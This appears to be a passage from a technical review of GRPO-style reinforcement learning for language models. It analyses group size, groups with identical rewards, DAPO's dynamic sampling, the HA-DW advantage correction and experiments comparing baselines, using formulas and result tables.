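Here $c_1$ measures how much the gradients vary between prompts, $c_2$ is the oracle's noise from sampling answers, and $c_3$ is the extra noise from estimating the baseline. If the trainer can afford $N$ answers per step, then $B=N/G$ and the error becomes

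$$\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G}\Big).$$

Larger groups increase the first term and reduce the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best group size:

$$G^*=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

The budget $N$ cancels out, so $G^*$ depends on the model and the prompts but not on how many answers the trainer can sample. Zhou and colleagues therefore call it universal. A trainer who has found $G^*$ for a task needn't search again after doubling the budget.

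Relating gradient error to the quality of the trained model takes more assumptions. The rewards must be bounded, the objective must be smooth, and the squared gradient must be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the current expected reward and the best achievable one. The last condition is awkward for language models because a model that almost never solves a prompt has a large gap but a tiny gradient, so the fixed multiple may have to be extremely small.

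Under these assumptions, Zhou and colleagues bound the gap that remains after training. With a constant learning rate, the bound levels off at a value proportional to the worst gradient error. With a learning rate that falls as one over the step number, the bound falls at the same rate, and the gradient error can determine its size. These bounds are smallest at $G^*$, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

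Zhou and colleagues' main analysis also covers only plain gradient steps with the leave-one-out mean. They treat GRPO's divisor, the probability ratios and the KL penalty in a supplement. The constants are worst cases over all parameter values, and Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating them at a few representative values, such as the reference model's. Both constants can change as the model learns, so the best group size early in training may not be the best later.

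The exact error formula suggests that the choice of $G$ often matters little near the optimum. When noise dominates, $c_2$ and $c_3$ should be about equal, because both consist mainly of $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ averaged over prompts. If they are equal and the best group size is 32, the squared error exceeds its minimum by only 2% at $G=16$ or $G=64$, by 7% to 8% at $G=8$ or $G=128$, by about a quarter at $G=4$, and by 88% at $G=2$. The error changes little near the optimum because the middle term, which doesn't depend on $G$, is far larger there than the other two.

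### Training runs with a fixed number of answers per step

Zhou and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers per step. Group sizes ranged from 4 answers (256 prompts per step) to 128 answers (8 prompts per step). They trained five models at each group size and tested them at several points between steps 200 and 800. Groups of 32 gave the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, and groups of 16 came very close at steps 300 and 800. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The results are consistent with a stable optimum near 32, but also with a broad range of group sizes that work about equally well.

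A second experiment varied the budget. It used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the harder MATH dataset, with only one run per setting because of the cost. The table gives the final test accuracy in percent.

| Answers per step | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ | $G=64$ | $G=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.77 | 74.91 | 77.53 | 76.27 | 78.17 | 77.43 |
| 2,048 | 77.03 | 76.79 | 76.97 | 77.93 | 78.19 | 76.65 |
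| 4,096 | 76.91 | 77.13 | 77.01 | 76.73 | 77.03 | 77.57 |

Groups of 64 did best with the two smaller budgets and groups of 128 with the largest. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the optimum moved because the training set has a limited number of prompts, a limit their theory ignores. But the theory predicts a curve with one peak, and the results in the first row fall and rise twice before falling again, so noise between runs is evidently about as large as the effect of group size. All six results in the last row lie within 0.9 percentage points of each other, so the apparent move from 64 to 128 may be chance.

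*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the idea of a universal optimum. It reports training 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models using GRPO with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. Groups of 32 gave the lowest error rate for a given number of distinct prompts. When computation was fixed instead, small groups did best at low budgets and large groups at high ones.

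However, Tan and colleagues list one batch size for all their runs and note that $G$ changes the computation per update, so a larger group apparently meant more answers per step rather than fewer prompts. With $B$ fixed, every term in the error formula falls with $G$ or stays the same. Larger groups therefore always reduce the noise, and their only drawback is fewer steps for the same computation. Many noisy steps work well early in training, but accurate steps matter more once progress slows. The result may therefore be about the total number of answers per step, and it doesn't conflict with a fixed $G^*$ for dividing that total between prompts.

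### How often a group is silent

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group (all right or all wrong) is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

The table gives this chance for two difficulties. The last column is Bay and Yearick's average over the Big-Math problems for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Group size | Silent at $p=0.5$ | Silent at $p=0.05$ or $0.95$ | Silent on Big-Math |
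|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90.5% | not given |
| 4 | 12.5% | 81% | 59% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 66% | 44% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 44% | 32% |
| 32 | negligible | 19% | 23% |
| 64 | negligible | 4% | 17% |

Bay and Yearick checked the 44% by drawing groups of 8 from the 64 recorded answers to each problem, and got 43%. They call 11.2% of the problems silent at any group size, because the model got them right every time or wrong every time in 64 attempts. This claim is too strong, because a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of producing no right answer in 64 attempts. Some of these problems would therefore produce a mixed group eventually.

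The share of silent groups also changes during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulation it rose towards 100%, because for more and more prompts every answer in the group was correct. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) also reports that most groups of 8 were silent under uniform sampling.

These percentages make small groups look worse than they are. The noise formula above already includes silent groups, so they add no further noise. A right answer contributes to the update unless all the other answers in its group are right too, so the chance that it contributes is $1-p^{G-1}$. On a prompt with $p=0.05$, this is 95% even at $G=2$. A thousand answers to such prompts contain about 50 right ones, and pairs use 47 or 48 of them, although nine pairs in ten are silent. Almost all the answers in silent pairs are wrong, and wrong answers are plentiful. The main disadvantage of pairs is that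 they compare each right answer with only one wrong one, which is noisy.

*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on robot control, offers indirect evidence on how quickly silent groups stop being a problem as group size increases. Its method uses a measure of quality to tell attempts apart when they all succeeded or all failed, so the model can still learn from silent groups. With 512 attempts per update, the method helped most at $G=8$ and less at $G=16$, and made almost no difference at $G=32$. Trainers can also discard silent groups and sample replacements, which raises a separate question about bias.

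### Under GRPO, group size changes the objective

With rewards of 0 and 1, the length of GRPO's expected update on a prompt is proportional to the average group standard deviation, which is lower in small groups than its large-group value of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. To see by how much, let $\bar r$ be the group's success rate, which has variance $p(1-p)/G$. The function $\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)}$ curves downwards, so averaging it over random groups gives less than its value at $p$. A second-order expansion puts the average at

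$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Big(1-\frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}\Big).$$

Bay and Yearick use this to derive a rule for how large a group must be for GRPO's expected update to come within a chosen fraction of its large-group value. The expansion underestimates the required group size for very easy and very hard prompts, so they also calculate the exact sizes.

| Success probability | $G$ for 90% | $G$ for 95% | $G$ for 99% |
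|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

They call this fraction the "fidelity" of the gradient and conclude that hard prompts need much larger groups. The name is misleading if the aim is to raise the average success rate, because larger groups bring the gradient closer to that of the arcsine objective.

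At $G=2$, GRPO does not weight prompts by difficulty, because its advantages for a mixed pair are +1 and −1, the same as RLOO's. As $G$ grows, a prompt with $p=0.05$ gains weight relative to one with $p=0.5$. The ratio of their weights is 1 at $G=2$, 1.06 at $G=4$, 1.33 at $G=8$ and 1.69 at $G=16$, and it approaches 2.29. Varying group size under GRPO therefore also changes the objective.

### Two answers per prompt

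In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO works by contrasting right answers with wrong ones and doesn't need an accurate baseline. They compare it to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They see a group mainly as a way to form such pairs, so two answers should be enough.

The pairwise formula shows that contrasting answers and subtracting a baseline give the same update. The leave-one-out update is the average over all pairs in the group, which is one pair for a group of 2 and 120 overlapping pairs for a group of 16. Using each answer in several pairs reduces noise. By the approximation $V/(G-1)$, one group of 16 has a squared error of $V/15$ on its prompt, while eight separate pairs on the same prompt would have $V/8$, although separate pairs can instead cover eight different prompts.

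Wu and colleagues compared groups of 2 and 16 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained all three models on MATH, and the two Qwen2.5-Math models also on 7,500 questions from DAPO-Math-17k, another mathematics dataset. Every batch had 512 answers, either 2 for each of 256 prompts or 16 for each of 32. All runs went through the training questions ten times, so those with groups of 2 used 150,000 answers in total and those with groups of 16 used 1.2 million. The runs with groups of 2 also made an eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate eightfold for these runs to compensate.

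They calculated that the pairs kept 98.1% of the performance of the larger groups while using 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, for example, took about 2 hours instead of 8.5, and its accuracy on 500 MATH test problems was 69.3% instead of 70.2%.

The 98.1% somewhat overstates how well pairs did, because it includes what the models could do before training. The published accuracies, averaged over all models and tests, are 38.3% for pairs and 39.4% for groups of 16. Pairs produced about 94% as much improvement over the starting models as groups of 16, which is still impressive for an eighth of the answers. They did worse in all 15 comparisons on the two smaller models but better in 6 of the 10 on the 7-billion-parameter model.

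This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size. The two versions also differed in learning rate, number of updates and total answers, and GRPO's divisor gave them different objectives. A run with groups of 16, the higher learning rate and only 150,000 answers would show whether the saving came from using pairs or from stopping sooner with larger steps. Wu and colleagues also trained with groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 without the divisor, which removes the difference in objective. The four runs progressed similarly, and training reward rose with the total number of answers. Larger groups still had more answers, because every version was again trained on the questions the same number of times.

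Wu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that small groups should lose little, because a batch's gradient noise depends on its total number of answers, which is 512 in both versions. They treat the answers as independent terms of equal variance and overlook the noisier baseline in small groups. With the same total number of answers, a gradient estimate from pairs can have up to about 1.9 times the squared error of one from groups of 16, though the ratio is lower if gradients differ a lot between prompts.

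They also answer the worry that two attempts are too few for a hard question. Eight visits with 2 attempts each are at least as likely to produce a right answer as one visit with 16, provided the model's chance of success never falls below its starting level. The later visits also benefit from what the model has learned in between. But eight visits require eight times as many passes through the questions. In the main experiment both versions made ten passes, so the version with groups of 2 made only 20 attempts at each question, while the version with groups of 16 made 160.

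### Different group sizes for different prompts

The number of answers can vary between prompts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) keeps the total at $B\times G$ but chooses a separate group size for each prompt.

Which prompts should get more answers depends on the goal. Bay and Yearick's rule gives more answers to very hard and very easy prompts. To reach 95% of the large-group update, a prompt with $p=0.05$ needs 69 answers and one with $p=0.5$ needs 11. Minimising the noise in the plain gradient requires the opposite allocation. Each prompt's error is roughly $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2/(G_x-1)$, where $G_x$ is its group size. For a fixed total number of answers, the sum of these errors is smallest when $G_x-1$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}$. If score vectors have similar lengths across prompts, the prompt with $p=0.5$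 should then get about 2.3 times as many answers beyond the first as the one with $p=0.05$.

Under GRPO, unequal groups also change the prompts' weights through the divisor, and switching to the leave-one-out mean doesn't correct this.

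## Does discarding groups with identical rewards bias the gradient?

Groups with identical rewards contribute nothing to a group-relative update, so many trainers discard them and some theoretical analyses leave them out. Yang and colleagues left them out and concluded that group-relative advantages are too low for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. Their result is correct for rewards of 0 and 1, but it concerns the advantages in groups with differing rewards and doesn't imply that the gradient is biased. Whether discarding groups with identical rewards biases the gradient depends on what the trainer replaces them with.

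### The error within mixed groups

Let $p$ be the probability that the model solves a prompt and $\bar r$ the group mean. Over all groups, $\bar r$ averages $p$. All-right groups occur with probability $p^G$ and have a mean of 1, so they contribute $p^G$ to that average, and all-wrong groups contribute 0. Mixed groups must supply the remaining $p-p^G$. Dividing by the probability of a mixed group gives

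$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}.$$

The average group mean among the kept groups is above $p$ for hard prompts ($p<0.5$), because discarding groups with identical rewards then mostly removes all-wrong groups, which have the lowest mean. It is below $p$ for easy prompts and equal to $p$ at 0.5. The table shows how far it is above $p$ for hard prompts. At success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.95, it is below $p$ by the same amounts as it is above $p$ at 0.25 and 0.05.

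| Group size | Error at $p=0.25$ | Error at $p=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.112 | 0.220 |
| 8 | 0.028 | 0.099 |
| 16 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

A mixed pair always has a mean of 0.5, which explains the first row. Any mixed group has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least $1/G$. If $p$ is below $1/G$, the mean is therefore above $p$ in every mixed group, and all the advantages are too low.

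Yang and colleagues are mainly worried about the rare right answers to hard prompts. For these, the restriction to mixed groups makes almost no difference. Their current version gives the average advantage of a right answer in a mixed group as

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}.$$

At $p=0.25$ and $G=8$ this is 0.656, while the ideal advantage is 0.75. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the constant factor 7/8 that the group mean introduces, since $1-p^{G-1}$ is 0.9999 here. Using the leave-one-out mean removes that factor.

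Restricting the average to mixed groups matters much more for wrong answers. At $p=0.05$ and $G=8$, a wrong answer in a mixed group has an average advantage of −0.145 instead of the ideal −0.05. But 70% of wrong answers to such a prompt are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero, so the average over all groups is −0.044, again 7/8 of the ideal value.

### Why the gradient stays unbiased

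The expected update is an average over all groups. Groups with identical rewards add zero to it whether or not the analysis counts them, so with the group mean as the baseline, the expected update is still $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) proves that this holds even if all the attempts in a group face the same random events in a simulated environment.

An earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper called the group-relative advantage "inherently biased", although it also said that leaving out groups with identical rewards doesn't change the course of training. Its theorem compared the average estimated advantage in mixed groups with the ideal advantage of a particular answer. Read literally, the theorem is false for wrong answers to hard prompts, because the estimated advantages in a group always average zero and a wrong answer's ideal advantage is negative.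 The current proof correctly averages the difference between the two. It also states that the error averages zero when all groups are included, and the conclusion now uses the term "conditional estimation bias".

Correcting the error perfectly would actually introduce a gradient bias. Suppose a trainer somehow knew $p$ and gave every answer in a mixed group its ideal advantage, $r-p$, while still ignoring silent groups. Subtracting what the silent groups would have contributed from the true gradient leaves an expected update of

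$$\big(1-(1-p)\,p^{G-1}-p\,(1-p)^{G-1}\big)\,\nabla p.$$

The factor in front depends on $p$. With pairs, it is 0.905 for a prompt with $p=0.05$ and 0.5 for one with $p=0.5$, so the harder prompt gains weight. The group mean gives both prompts a factor of 0.5, even though its error on the harder prompt is 0.45. At $G=8$, the factors with the ideal advantages are 0.965 and 0.992, so both the distortion and the benefit are small. To use the ideal advantages correctly, the trainer would also have to apply them in silent groups.

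Yang and colleagues extend their theorem to advantages divided by the group's standard deviation. On a prompt with $p=0.05$, dividing by the true standard deviation would give a right answer an advantage of 4.36, but at $G=8$ no advantage can exceed 2.65. They count this gap as another underestimate. The same limit keeps GRPO's extra weight on hard prompts modest in small groups, so removing it would move the update further from the gradient of the average success rate.

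Their other extension, to graded rewards, needs a different definition of a silent group because exact ties have probability zero when rewards vary continuously. They instead leave out groups whose rewards all lie within a chosen distance of each other. Those groups have non-zero advantages, so discarding them could bias the gradient.

### Three ways to replace a silent group

Let $D(x)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $x$, $q_x=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$ the probability that its group has mixed rewards, and $u_x$ its expected update when the trainer keeps every group. Groups with identical rewards contribute zero, so the average update from a mixed group is $u_x/q_x$.

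**Drawing fresh prompts.** The trainer discards silent groups and keeps drawing prompts at random until the batch has enough mixed groups. A kept group then belongs to prompt $x$ with probability $D(x)\,q_x/\bar q$, where $\bar q$ is the average chance of a mixed group. The expected update is

$$\sum_x\frac{D(x)\,q_x}{\bar q}\cdot\frac{u_x}{q_x}=\frac{1}{\bar q}\sum_x D(x)\,u_x.$$

The chance $q_x$ cancels, which leaves the original expected update multiplied by $1/\bar q$. For example, with groups of 8 and two equally common prompts with $p=0.5$ and $p=0.05$, the harder prompt supplies only a quarter of the kept groups. But the average update from its kept groups is about three times the average over all its groups, including those discarded. Both prompts therefore get 1.5 times their original expected update.

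This argument holds for any method in which silent groups have zero advantages. Discarding them therefore doesn't change the direction of GRPO's expected gradient, which keeps the difficulty weighting from GRPO's divisor. The argument doesn't hold for the basic form of REINFORCE++, where silent groups also contribute to the gradient. If the batch mean is 0.5 and $G=8$, discarding silent groups multiplies the expected gradient of a prompt with $p=0.05$ or 0.95 by 0.65 and that of a prompt with $p=0.5$ by 0.99. The argument also requires the trainer to select groups only by whether their rewards differ. Filling the batch with whichever mixed groups finish first would favour prompts with short answers.

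If the trainer instead resamples each prompt until it gets a mixed group, every prompt supplies one mixed group, so the factor $1/q_x$ does not cancel. The expected update becomes $\sum_x D(x)\,u_x/q_x$, which has a different direction.

| Success probability | Chance of a mixed group, $G=8$ | Weight $1/q_x$, $G=8$ | Weight $1/q_x$, $G=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 90% | 1.11 | 1.01 |
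| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 1.76 | 1.23 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 2.97 | 1.79 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 12.9 | 6.73 |

In GRPO, these weights multiply the weights that come from dividing by the group's standard deviation. At $G=8$, a prompt with $p=0.05$ then has 3.9 times the weight of one with $p=0.5$, compared with 1.33 times when the trainer keeps every group.

For groups of two without a divisor, $1/q_x$ is $1/(2p(1-p))$, so training maximises the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of $p$. Davis and Recht find nearly the same objective when GRPO divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. They also show that sampling until a fixed number of correct answers appear and averaging only those answers' scores gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of $\log p$.

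Some researchers want this change of objective. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from the objective $\log p$, which weights each prompt's gradient by $1/p$, and shows that a trainer can implement these weights by sampling more answers to harder prompts. One version of the method samples answers to each prompt until enough of them are right.

A model would learn nothing from groups with identical rewards even if the trainer kept them, and drawing fresh prompts doesn't reduce a hard prompt's share of the expected update. Xiong and colleagues' criticism of ordinary filtering, that a model can't learn hard prompts whose groups the trainer keeps discarding, therefore supports sampling more answers to those prompts. This can take a lot of compute. By a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a prompt with $p=0.1$ needs about 10 answers on average to produce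 both a right and a wrong one.

A trainer can also permanently delete a prompt from the training set after a group whose rewards are all, or nearly all, the same. This changes $D(x)$. Deletion is harmless if the model always or never solves the prompt, because the prompt's true gradient is then zero, but a few answers can't establish that. A prompt with $p=0.05$ has a 66% chance of producing an all-wrong group of 8 on its first visit, and deleting it then would remove it when the model had the most to learn from it.

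*ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes prompts with an observed success rate above 0.8. A prompt that the model solves 70% of the time would exceed this threshold in about a quarter of groups of 8. At each step, the method also skips groups in which more than half the answers are right. These groups have informative advantages, so skipping them shifts the training towards hard prompts, as intended.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a gentler scheme that periodically re-tests the whole training set and keeps the prompts of intermediate difficulty. Dropped prompts can return, but the selection is out of date between tests. The paper's own method predicts each prompt's difficulty before sampling and skips those predicted to be too easy or too hard. This saves the computation of generating groups with identical rewards, but it also skips some prompts that would have produced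 differing rewards, so it too changes the prompts' weights in the gradient.

### DAPO's dynamic sampling

The best-known filter of this kind is the "dynamic sampling" in *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University built on GRPO. DAPO's pseudocode shows that it replaces discarded groups by drawing fresh prompts. The formula for its objective requires only that each group contain both right and wrong answers, so it would also fit resampling the same prompt, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes dynamic sampling that way. In the pseudocode, DAPO samples a batch of prompts with $G$ answers each, discards the groups with identical rewards, adds the rest to a buffer, and repeats with new prompts until the buffer is full. The model doesn't change while the buffer fills, so dynamic sampling rescales GRPO's expected update without changing its direction.

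Replacing groups with identical rewards amounts to using a larger batch whenever such groups are common. These groups add zero to the update, so the sum over the mixed groups equals the sum over all the groups sampled, and only the divisor differs. This assumes there is no separate KL penalty, which groups with identical rewards would still affect. DAPO has no such penalty. Each step is less noisy than a step with the original number of groups, but it takes more sampling.

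Comparisons that count only update steps therefore overstate the efficiency of dynamic sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that the number of sampling rounds can be several times the number of reported steps. The DAPO team still found that their model reached the same performance sooner, and they argue that the extra sampling need not take much longer, because generation time depends mostly on a few very long answers. Adding dynamic sampling to all their other changes raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%.

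Other experiments showed no such gain. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% on four mathematics tests after plain GRPO and 70.6% when the trainer replaced groups with identical rewards. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports no improvement in accuracy with groups of 8. These results fit the view that dynamic sampling acts like a larger batch, which helps when gradient noise limits progress and otherwise mainly adds computation.

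### HA-DW, the proposed correction

Yang and colleagues' remedy for the error in mixed groups is History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), which multiplies each advantage by a factor based on how hard the prompt appears:

1. Compute the share of right answers in the current batch, $y_t$.
2. Keep a running estimate $C$ of the model's overall success rate. After each batch, replace it by $(1-\eta_t)\,C+\eta_t\,y_t$. The step $\eta_t$ is proportional to the standard deviation of $C$ over recent batches, so the estimate adapts faster when it has been changing a lot.
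3. Compare each group's mean $\bar r$ with the value of $C$ from before the current batch. A group below $C$ counts as hard and a group above it as easy.
4. Multiply the advantage of each right answer by $\lambda e^{C-\bar r}$ and that of each wrong answer by $\lambda e^{\bar r-C}$, where $\lambda$ is a constant.

On hard prompts this strengthens the push towards right answers and weakens the push away from wrong ones. On easy prompts it does the opposite. For the hard group (1, 0, 0, 0) with $C=0.58$ and $\lambda=1$, GRPO's advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 become 2.41 and −0.42.

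The factor doesn't match the error it is supposed to correct. The error changes sign at $p=0.5$, while the correction changes sign at $C$. The error also shrinks rapidly as the group size $G$ grows, but the formula for the factor doesn't include $G$.

Even at $G=8$ the correction is too strong. For a prompt with $p=0.25$ and a group with $\bar r=0.25$, Yang and colleagues' formulas give a required factor of about 1.03 for right answers and 0.90 for wrong ones, a ratio of 1.15. With $C=0.5$, HA-DW's two factors have a ratio of 1.65, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The proof that HA-DW reduces the error assumes that $\lambda$ is in a suitable range. That range depends on the prompt and on whether the answer is right, but the training runs use one value throughout.

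Correcting advantages using the observed group mean is also a problem because the theorem averages over groups at a fixed $p$, but a trainer sees one group and has to guess $p$. If all success probabilities are equally common, as Yang and colleagues assume in one corollary, prompts with one right answer out of 8 have an average $p$ of 0.2. The observed mean of 0.125 is then too low, so the right answer's advantage is already too high before HA-DW increases it.

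Their own measurements show no consistent underestimate either. They took prompts for which Qwen3-4B-Base had produced one right answer out of 8, and sampled 128 new answers to each. If the group of 8 had made a prompt look too easy, fewer than 16 of the 128 should be right. Fewer than 16 were right for 24 of 50 prompts from the MATH dataset and 15 of 50 from DAPO-Math-17k. They also tested prompts with one wrong answer out of 8, and fewer than 16 of the 128 new answers were wrong for 12 of 50 MATH prompts and 21 of 50 DAPO-Math-17k prompts.

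### What explains HA-DW's gains?

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH questions with groups of 8. They added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a GRPO variant that applies clipping to whole answers instead of tokens. They list filtering as switched off in every run, even those labelled DAPO, so the runs don't test dynamic sampling. HA-DW raised average accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on five mathematics benchmarks and by 1.6 to 3.4 points on two programming benchmarks.

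Adding HA-DW to GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 46.5% to 48.7%. Five repeated runs of each method confirmed an improvement on every mathematics benchmark. HA-DW leads to longer answers, but it still gained 1.5 points when both methods generated the same total number of tokens. The improvement in these experiments therefore looks real.

Any benefit from HA-DW can't come from removing a gradient bias in the baseline, because the baseline had none. Davis and Recht showed that each prompt's expected update in GRPO is a weight times $\nabla p$. Their result also covers HA-DW, because its factor depends only on the group's rewards and on $C$, which comes from earlier batches. Before clipping, HA-DW can therefore change the expected update only by changing how much each prompt counts.

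The new weights do not quite match Yang and colleagues' claim that HA-DW shifts learning from easy prompts to hard ones. The table shows the weights that HA-DW adds to GRPO's own at $G=8$, relative to a prompt with $p=0.5$.

| Running estimate $C$ | $p=0.05$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 1 | 1.11 |

Easy prompts also gain weight. When the model solves a prompt 95% of the time, most of the expected gradient comes from making the rare wrong answers less likely, and HA-DW amplifies that part of the gradient. Hard prompts gain more weight than easy ones only once $C$ has risen above 0.5.

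Several of the paper's experiments suggest that the gains came from this weighting rather than from removing the advantage error. Doubling the group size to 16 removes about 90% of the error at $p=0.25$ and 60% at $p=0.05$, but it raised GRPO's average by only half a point, to 47.0%. Larger groups also change the noise and GRPO's own weights, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error. Replacing $C$ with a fixed threshold gave 48.1% at 0.4, 47.8% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 0.6. If the gain came from correcting the error, 0.5 should have been the best of the three. Applying HA-DW only to hard prompts gave 48.2%, about three quarters of the full gain.

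The effect of $\lambda$ is harder to explain. It multiplies every advantage equally, and the runs used a version of Adam and no KL penalty, so it should hardly matter. Yet the average ranged from 46.5% at $\lambda=0.5$ to 48.7% at $\lambda=1.3$, a spread as large as HA-DW's whole gain. At $\lambda=1$ the gain was only 0.9 points. Gradient clipping may account for some of this. The reported 48.7% is also the best result from seven values of $\lambda$ on the same benchmarks, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

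Yang and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would compare HA-DW with a plain weighting of prompts that has the same $\nabla p$ weights but doesn't change the balance between right and wrong answers within a group. Trainers can also give hard prompts more weight without any claim about bias, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) does by amplifying the advantages of their rare right answers, on top of DAPO's dynamic sampling.

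Such weighting is risky when a right answer may be a lucky guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) notes that GRPO gives a lone right answer in a group of 16 the same large advantage, 3.87, whether the model reasoned correctly or guessed. The problem is small for mathematics questions with open answers and larger where guessing often succeeds. Faulty checkers create a similar risk. When Yang and colleagues flipped the rewards on some hard prompts, HA-DW's gain over GRPO fell from 2.2 points to 0.6.

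## Experiments on which mean to subtract

In theory, the choice of mean should make little difference to training. The group mean and the leave-one-out mean give updates that differ only in scale when groups are of equal size, and the batch mean changes only the noise. A training comparison can therefore distinguish these baselines only if noise limits progress and the runs are otherwise identical, but most published comparisons also change the divisor or the number of prompts.

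### Six baselines on one small model

Zeng and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and 2, 4 or 8 answers per question, and repeated every setting with five random seeds.

Two of their six baselines are new here. ReMax uses the reward of one extra answer, which the model produces by always choosing its most probable next token. Batch leave-one-out uses the mean reward of all the other prompts. The table gives the average final test accuracy in percent. The average was 40.0% before training.

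| Baseline | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (group mean) | 53.68 | 56.24 | 58.28 |
| RLOO (leave-one-out mean) | 54.49 | 56.34 | 58.31 |
| REINFORCE++ (batch mean) | 54.82 | 55.27 | 57.30 |
| Batch leave-one-out | 54.19 | 56.06 | 57.22 |
| ReMax | 54.70 | 56.47 | 57.76 |
| Shrinkage | 55.22 | 57.33 | 58.93 |

The results in the table span 5.25 points, mostly because of the number of answers per question. Runs with 8 answers per question trained on four times as many answers as runs with 2, and they averaged about 3.5 points higher. For a given number of answers per question, the best and worst baselines are 1.5 to 2.1 points apart.

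Some of the remaining gap is chance. The scores of runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and a gap of less than one point could easily be due to chance.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the gap between GRPO and RLOO is 0.81 points with 2 answers per group, 0.10 with 4 and 0.03 with 8. They don't state whether their GRPO runs divided by the group's standard deviation, but with 2 answers and rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's update is parallel to RLOO's either way. The 0.81-point gap must therefore come from chance or from a side effect such as gradient clipping.

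The two batch-level baselines are also nearly identical, because leaving out one of 64 prompts hardly changes the mean. But REINFORCE++ came second with 2 answers and last with 4, while batch leave-one-out came fifth both times. Zeng and colleagues' remark that batch-level baselines do relatively well with 2 answers is therefore based mainly on the REINFORCE++ result.

The trend is clearer when similar baselines are pooled. With 2 answers per question, GRPO and RLOO average 0.4 points below the two batch-level baselines, but they average 0.6 points above them with 4 answers and 1.0 above with 8. Each difference has a standard error of about 0.3, so only the last is clearly more than chance. The trend still matches the error formulas, which predict it because only the leave-one-out mean improves much in larger groups. A crossover between 2 and 4 answers would mean that the variance of success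 rates across questions is between one-third and one times the average variance within a question.

The shrinkage baseline, which mixes the leave-one-out mean with the mean of the other prompts, scored highest at every group size. Its average lead over RLOO was 0.78 points, nearly three times the standard error, so the advantage is probably real but small.

### Shrinkage against RLOO in larger runs

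Zeng and colleagues also compared shrinkage with RLOO on larger models and other tasks, changing only the baseline. Neither version divided by a standard deviation. On mathematics, with 64 questions per step and 4 answers per question, shrinkage gave higher accuracy than RLOO for three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The relative gains for the two Qwen2.5-Math models were 2.3% to 5.5%. On geometry problems with diagrams, the relative gains were 4.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 3.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

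The table shows some of the other results. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the model must use each person's statements to work out who is lying, and puzzles with more people are harder. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests on which a model's answers are judged against a reference model's.

| Test | RLOO | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with 4 to 6 people, accuracy | 49.8% | 65.8% |
| Puzzles with 6 to 8 people, accuracy | 28.8% | 33.3% |
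| Arena-Hard, first version, win rate | 55.3% | 56.7% |
| Arena-Hard, second version, win rate | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Arena creative writing, win rate | 20.2% | 23.4% |

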